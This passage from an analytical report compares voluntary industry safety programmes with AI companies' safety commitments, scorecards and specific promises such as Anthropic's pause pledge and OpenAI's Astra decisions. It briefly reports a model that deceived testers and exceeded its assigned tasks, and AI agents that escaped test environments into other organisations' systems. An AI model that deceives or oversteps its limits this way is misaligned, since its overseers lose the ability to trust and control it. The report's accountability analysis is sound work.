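When a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants join at once, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used this to estimate the effect of membership itself. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers compared plants whose owners had reasons to join that arose at other plants with similar plants whose owners did not.

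The results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset more than three years of that decline.

Simple averages give the opposite impression. In an earlier version of the study, which covered somewhat fewer plants, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, while non-members' fell by 2.6%. The association could have quoted those figures accurately as proof of success.

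The method depends on events in New Jersey affecting Louisiana only through membership. If Dow also used its new equipment in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was, and the true effect would be worse than 15.9%. If Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the pressure, the programme would look worse than it was. The researchers tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't rule out every link between plants.

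An increase in pollution is harder to explain than no change. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that membership may bring fewer government inspections and discourage boycotts. A company that got these benefits just by joining would have less reason to spend money on cleaner production, as the symbolic-adoption explanation predicts. The results don't show directly that this happened, and they cover only pollution. Bhopal was an accident, so a programme could fail to reduce everyday pollution and still make another such disaster less likely.

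Responsible Care did not require outside certification before 2002. The data in both studies end before then, so the poor results apply to a programme in which companies assessed themselves.

### What differed between the programmes

Treating the pact's main promises separately makes the comparison more useful, because the same organisers ran all of them.

| Promise | How precise it was | Who could check it | Who benefits most | Members compared with non-members |
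| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register routes | Valid records for at least 90% of blocks | Anyone, from public data | The member, and networks that use the records | Clearly better |
| Filter customers' routes | No false announcements passed on | Anyone, for routes visible in public data | Mostly other networks | Somewhat better |
| Block forged addresses | No forged packets let out | Someone testing from inside the network | Almost entirely other networks | No clear difference |
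| Reduce chemical pollution | No amount specified | Outsiders, using plants' reported releases | People near the plants | Worse than comparable plants |

Penalties can't explain these differences, since neither programme was enforcing any when the researchers measured its members' conduct. Precise wording may help, but it isn't enough, because the rule on forged addresses is as clear as the rule on registration. The White House commitments of 2023 came with no monitoring, and in this respect they are closer to the pollution code than to the registration rule.

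The effects of outside checking and self-interest are harder to separate. The promise that members kept best was both the easiest to check and the most useful to them. Blocking traffic with forged addresses was neither, and it was also optional for most members. It is compulsory for cloud companies, so they could provide a better test, but only 21 of their networks belonged to the pact in May 2022.

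The programmes also admitted members differently. MANRS checks applicants, so its members should look better than average when they join. Responsible Care took in every company in the trade association, including any that wanted only the association's other benefits. Nobody has yet corrected the MANRS figures for self-selection as thoroughly as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did for chemicals, and doing so might remove part of the contrast.

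King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, though competition law often limits how far an industry can punish its own members. The American nuclear industry got around this limit through the government regulator. Its association inspects power plants and has twice passed its findings to the regulator, which can carry out its own inspection. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a plant to shut down.

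## Scorecards of AI companies' safety promises

Unlike network operators and chemical companies, AI companies leave few public records that outsiders can check their safety promises against, so scorecards of those promises rely mostly on what the companies say about themselves. The scorecards look contradictory, since OpenAI got 83% on one and 33% on another.

### What specialists supported in 2023

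Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts in April and May 2023, shortly before the White House commitments, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI companies. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice, and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices, including tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming and outside audits of models, each had 98% agreement.

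Company staff were more enthusiastic than the others, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people at think tanks and other non-profits. They were less enthusiastic about two practices that could cost their employers a lot: pausing development after finding a dangerous ability (1.4, compared with 1.9 for other respondents) and telling a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics). The sample was so small that these two differences could be due to chance. But company staff were keener than academics on letting rival companies scrutinise their models (1.2 compared with 0.3), so they weren't simply avoiding outside checks.

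Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, and no answer committed an employer to anything. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and these people may think differently from the executives who decide when to release a model. The survey is more than three years old and records what specialists supported before the companies made their joint promises.

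### Who published the promised framework

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework, which was due before the February 2025 summit in France. According to METR, three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies when they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later had published one.

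Six signatories on METR's list have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), almost sixteen months after the deadline.

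Competition is a poor explanation for the missing documents. Writing a framework takes some staff time but need not slow down any model, since each company sets its own thresholds. Symbolic adoption fits better, because these companies got the publicity of signing in Seoul whether or not they followed up. But a company that cared only about appearances could have published a vague framework with little effort. It is also unclear how much the promise contributed to the twelve frameworks that exist, because California and the European Union were preparing laws that rely on such documents.

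### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the seven original signers, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 pieces, keeping the original wording. A company got a point for each piece that its own public documents showed it had carried out by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

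OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. The average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most capable models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. As with the routing pact, this may mean only that already careful companies were more likely to join.

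The companies earned some points for things they already did. Schuett and colleagues noted in May 2023 that red-teaming was common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two months before those companies promised the White House they would do it.

One of the three questions about model weights is whether the company limits access to "relevant personnel", which is the principle of least privilege. OpenAI and Microsoft scored the point because both described a secure research environment with access controls. Anthropic missed this point but scored the other two on weights, one of them for a programme to detect insider threats.

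The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score of the eight, at 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got no points for it. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the text lists among the eleven zeros but the charts show with all three points. Both figures are well below the next lowest average, 34%.

A company may score zero because it neglects the security of its model weights, or only because it doesn't say how it protects them. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but not on how they secure them, and a detailed account could help a thief. Four of the sixteen companies would get the point for limiting access if only four limited it properly and all of them said so, or if twelve did and only four said so.

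The results for bug bounties suggest that secrecy doesn't fully explain the low scores. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise the offer, since people won't respond to a bounty they haven't heard of. Yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average score was 34%. Some companies evidently neglected promises that they had no reason to keep quiet about. It is reasonable to suspect that neglect also explains some of the zeros on weights, but the scores can't show which ones.

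A company can also gain points by publishing a promise. Meta scored zero on model weights, but its February 2025 framework promises to restrict access at higher risk levels. A lenient scorer might give Meta a point for that, although the promise describes only what Meta plans to do if a model becomes dangerous enough.

Four of the 30 questions concern ways to mark or recognise audio and images made by AI, and companies whose models produce neither got all four points automatically. Such a company would have tied with Apple even if it had ignored every promise. Apple does have models that produce audio or images, and it got none of these four points.

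All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. The incentive explanation predicts this difference, because customers may buy a model for its abilities but seldom because the company disclosed its dangers.

Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with companies that said they had kept a promise. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public.

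The wording of the promises leaves room for such disagreements. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that a bounty could exclude many problems with AI models and still arguably comply. The article reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues, using documents from up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

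Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. Two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would have agreed on roughly 50%.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged only the text of the twelve published frameworks. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and based their 65 criteria on how industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it covers the practice partly and with few details, and up to 100% if its account is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

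Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

To see how much of the low scores was due to a demanding standard, Stelling and colleagues scored an imaginary company that copied the best existing text on every criterion. It would have the Emirati company G42's risk committee of managers and yearly outside audits, OpenAI's safety advisory group, Anthropic's executive responsible for risk and Nvidia's regular safety drills. It would score 54%, three times the median.

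| Part of risk management | Median framework | Composite of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance: who decides, advises and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding and describing dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. This is a good defence of the scores for analysis, where even the composite gets only 39%, because it is very hard to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The defence is much weaker for governance. AI companies can copy the risk officers and internal auditors that other industries have had for decades, yet governance is where the median framework falls furthest behind the best text that AI companies have already written.

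Three of these governance practices also appeared in the 2023 survey.

| Practice | Experts' average support in 2023, from −2 to 2 | Frameworks scoring 10% or less, of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chief risk officer | 1.4 | 8 |
| A risk committee on the board | 1.4 | 9 |
| An internal audit team | 1.3 | 9 |

The comparison is imperfect, because the experts answered for themselves and some of the twelve companies probably had no staff in the survey. A company such as Amazon may have internal auditors who look at AI risks but aren't mentioned in its framework. Still, respondents supported all three practices, and most companies haven't even promised to adopt them. Competition explains this only if the new officials would have real power. A risk officer's salary is trivial for these companies, but an officer who could stop a release might cost them months of sales.

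G42's framework came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write it. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, the first of which, from February 2026, weakened the company's promise to pause.

A company can also score well on its written commitments and still have poor practices. xAI scored 75% for committing to publish its risk assessments, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report test results. A company could raise its score by changing "may" to "will" throughout its framework, without changing anything it does.

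### Grades from a panel of seven

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence included company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows six of the nine companies.

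| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- |
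| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | F |

Existential safety, the weakest area, covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The highest grade in the table is D+, although the index's summary gives it as C-. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. Low grades partly reflect the state of the science, since no company has a proven way to control such systems. Without this area, Anthropic's overall grade would rise to a B- and OpenAI's to a C+, while Mistral would still fail.

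The grades for risk assessment are better evidence of conduct, because the reviewers looked at tests companies had run rather than at promises to run them. No company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship model would help people do harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, although 98% of the experts in the 2023 survey had supported outside audits of models. Outside testing was more common, but some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered to pay the testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

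The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade AI companies on how much they spend to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues counted what companies disclosed about protecting weights, and Stelling and colleagues read the companies' plans. None of them could observe whether an AI company practises least privilege. An outside auditor with access to a company's records could compare the permissions that staff hold with those they use, as Microsoft did for cloud accounts. The auditor could publish the percentage of permissions used without revealing how the company guards its weights.

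A company can get a bad grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and neither has published a framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues, neither signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral did sign, so its missing framework is an implementation gap.

### How one company gets such different scores

| Company | White House promises, from disclosures | Text of framework | Panel's overall grade |
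| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | No framework | F |

The companies rank in much the same order in every column, so most of the difference between columns comes from how strict the scoring is. A company that makes one vague remark about each of ten practices would score 100% if any relevant remark earns a point, but 25% if a vague remark earns a quarter of a point. Wang and colleagues awarded points for meeting a minimum standard, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with an ideal that they don't expect a young industry to have reached.

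The scorers read many of the same documents, so their similar rankings are weaker confirmation than independent rankings would be. The Future of Life Institute also based its framework indicators on SaferAI's and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading.

Where the order differs, the scorers were usually assessing different things. The text of Meta's framework scored one point higher than Google DeepMind's. Meta describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it would look for new dangers, while Google DeepMind more often says only that it may act. One point is too little to mean much when scoring takes so much judgement. The panel put Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because it had done more research on extreme risks and more thorough testing, and partly because of Meta's record on child safety.

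xAI is a clearer case. Stelling and colleagues gave it 22% for the way its framework identifies risks, the same as Google DeepMind. The panel gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in the tests it had run.

### The institute's campaigning and Mistral's complaint

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators make this objection more concrete. Companies can get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, but a careful company might have good reasons to do neither.

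These are only two of the ten indicators in one of the six areas. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each area equally, these two would determine about 3% of the overall grade. The reviewers' opinions probably matter more for existential safety, because a reviewer who thought the danger remote would be less likely to fail a company for having no plan.

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so customers can run them themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

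The complaint is partly fair. A company can't protect weights it has given away, and it can't cut off a criminal who runs the model on his own computer. But it can write down how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. That decision matters more for an open model, because the company can't take the weights back. Meta and Nvidia have released open models and also published frameworks.

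Tests of how models behave are a better answer to Mistral than another review of documents, because a company can't improve its test results by publishing more documents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. This suggests that the poor grades of open-model companies don't only reflect how little they publish. Mistral could reply that its customers add controls that a test of the model alone would miss. Researchers would have to test open models as businesses run them to settle this.

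## What became of particular promises by AI companies

A company can score well overall by keeping ten easy promises, even if it drops the hard one that matters most. The hardest promise to keep in the AI companies' frameworks is to stop building a model they can't make safe. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now allow themselves to do less than they first promised. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed work on one model, and in September it decided not to release another.

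### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind them (which also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months.
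2. It would design the tests to give a warning while the model was still short of the real danger.
3. If a test gave a warning and the protections for the next danger level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result.
4. If the danger was close, training would resume only once the protections were in place. If the test was too strict, Anthropic would write a new one and carry on.

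Anthropic's policy addressed some of the obvious excuses for not pausing. The company promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It added in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed for loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, but said it would consult governments first. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

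Anthropic kept many of the policy's smaller promises, though it reported some lapses. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. To avoid rushed work, it then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company which writes its own rules can respond to a lapse by relaxing the rule.

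Anthropic also kept a more demanding promise in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that month, still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

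By early 2026 Anthropic was less sure that its models were below the next thresholds. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It rewrote the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic still endorses the industry-wide measures but no longer promises to carry them out alone, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

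The new policy also reverses the 2023 footnote. Anthropic may now go ahead even if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If it does so, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

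### How the other companies qualified their promises

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could further develop only models whose risk it rated "high" or below after applying safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

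Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, said the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a danger level before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version said adoption of its measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Meta's February 2025 framework promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Separately, Axios reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that four companies, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments.

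OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to hold a company to, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind's clause sets no number of rivals that must adopt a measure before the company does. Meta's clause would let the company skip a precaution because of the expense, even if every rival took it.

### Whether pausing alone would help

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all the companies do. It says that if a careful company stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

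In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

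A company that pauses alone can reduce the total risk of catastrophe even if its rivals carry on. If a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, three rivals have a 3% chance each, and these chances are independent, the total risk is 9.6%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8.7%. Pausing would increase the total only if it made the rivals more dangerous, in this example by raising the risk from each of them above about 3.3%.

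The dispute is therefore largely about how a careful company affects the others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later introduced similar filters for biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the opposite effect, a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has measured their size.

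Anthropic did promise to delay in two situations, both involving models able to speed up AI research dramatically. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it can match their precautions. This is how a company would act in the stag hunt, where pausing is best if its rivals pause too.

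But the second condition is hard to meet, because Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about every such competitor. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing it, the chance of meeting the condition would be only 41%. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and admits that it will often lack enough information.

Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition alone doesn't explain why it changed the promise in 2026. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would help by the time models became this capable. It also says the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise before finding out how its rivals would respond to a pause.

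### The case against Anthropic

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on how firm its pause commitment was. The 2023 policy said that it would change over time, and required the board to approve any changes and the company to publish the new text. But it said to expect mostly incremental changes, and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment would have had good reason to think it was firmer than it proved to be.

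Anthropic also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't contain. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but it has no exception for a company whose rivals are more dangerous.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the statement appeared the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. The organisers cited the February revision as evidence and also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

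The statement's claim that Anthropic gained support from promises it later weakened is almost exactly the symbolic-adoption explanation. Anthropic did benefit from its reputation for safety, but it also spent money on the safeguards it introduced in 2025. A company that wanted only the reputation would have avoided that expense. The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is also unfair to the February revision, which the company announced in a long public post.

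The signatories include Nobel laureates and leading AI safety researchers, but also a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Their signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree it should pause.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic's policy on different grounds, saying it had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic could have kept every promise in the policy and still left much of the harm unaddressed.

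### OpenAI's slowdown and the model it shelved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them. In August 2026 the company applied this rule to a model called Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that later that month OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement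 learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI did not say when the run would resume.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, less than eight weeks after the first warning.

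OpenAI therefore slowed down while still facing competition, which counts against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough itself.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions.

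Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a model that was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. In November it released a successor, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so customers waited only a little longer for an upgrade.

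OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Any company would find it harder to hold back a model that customers like but that endangers other people. Still, the decision is some evidence against purely symbolic adoption, because OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a company acting mainly for credit would probably have announced it first.

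On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a training run's safety before they continue it. This is a new endorsement, and OpenAI called the most rigorous version an aspiration. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can publish unfavourable findings, they will be a better source on OpenAI's conduct than the company's own announcements.

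### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 Google and the other companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish a report with each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a model card on 16 April, which critics complained said little about safety, and a fuller technical report in June.

Google told TechCrunch that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, anybody could use the model for free, and calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the harm it can do. A company can reasonably try out a product before finishing the paperwork, but its promise to publish a report has little force if it can postpone the report by calling the release experimental.

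In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model in question.

Competition could explain why Google released the model before the report was ready, since waiting three weeks would have given rivals time. It is a weaker excuse for the report's delay, because Google could have started writing earlier. A lack of capability doesn't easily explain the delay either, given Google's staff. The delay probably did Google little harm, because customers could judge the model's abilities for themselves and few would have chosen another model over a missing safety document.

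Some reports in 2026 have been more prompt. OpenAI published its assessment of Astra's hacking ability no later than the model's launch. In February, Anthropic published a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for such models. Anthropic's new policy also requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and to discuss an especially risky model that it uses only internally within 30 days. These examples come from two companies that already publish a lot, so they don't show how promptly the industry reports.

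### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The team needed computing power for its experiments and would otherwise have had to compete for it with people building products.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, and the promise did not require that amount to increase as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

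OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Neither the original total nor the amount used is public, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall. Other OpenAI teams continued to work on the problem, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still spend the promised amount, though not on the team it was promised to.

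Incentives explain this case well. Computing power that OpenAI used for long-term safety was not available for products that would bring in money the same year. Competition made those products more urgent, but OpenAI knew about its competitors when it chose the figure.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% more computing power than the work being monitored. That is a lot of computing power to use for safety, but it is for monitoring current models rather than for research on controlling future ones, so it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise.

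### Who can reach the weights

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which is least privilege. In October 2024 the company described its plans in more detail:

- Employees would get temporary access to weights, "only via the smallest set of necessary permissions", and a colleague would have to approve it.
- Automated scans would build a complete inventory of the company's software.
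- Devices that missed critical updates would lose some of their access until someone had updated them.

Anthropic called these plans non-binding, though it said that many of the measures were already in place.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its stricter safeguards were active, but it met its security standard only after narrowing it that month. The earlier version did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick a model already on the market than to steal one. This may be true of that danger, but insiders are one of the main reasons for least privilege.

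In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

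The intrusion shows that Anthropic had not secured everything it holds, and that an outside supplier can give attackers a way in, as often happens at ordinary firms. If Anthropic's account is right, the weights stayed out of reach, which is what separating them from the business systems should achieve. But outsiders would need to see an attack aimed at the weights to know how strong the defences around them are.

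eWeek also reported that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, which suggests that some permissions had been broader than its staff or models needed. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company lists "weak access controls" among the security problems that have lasted for decades.

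### Cost, checking and outcome

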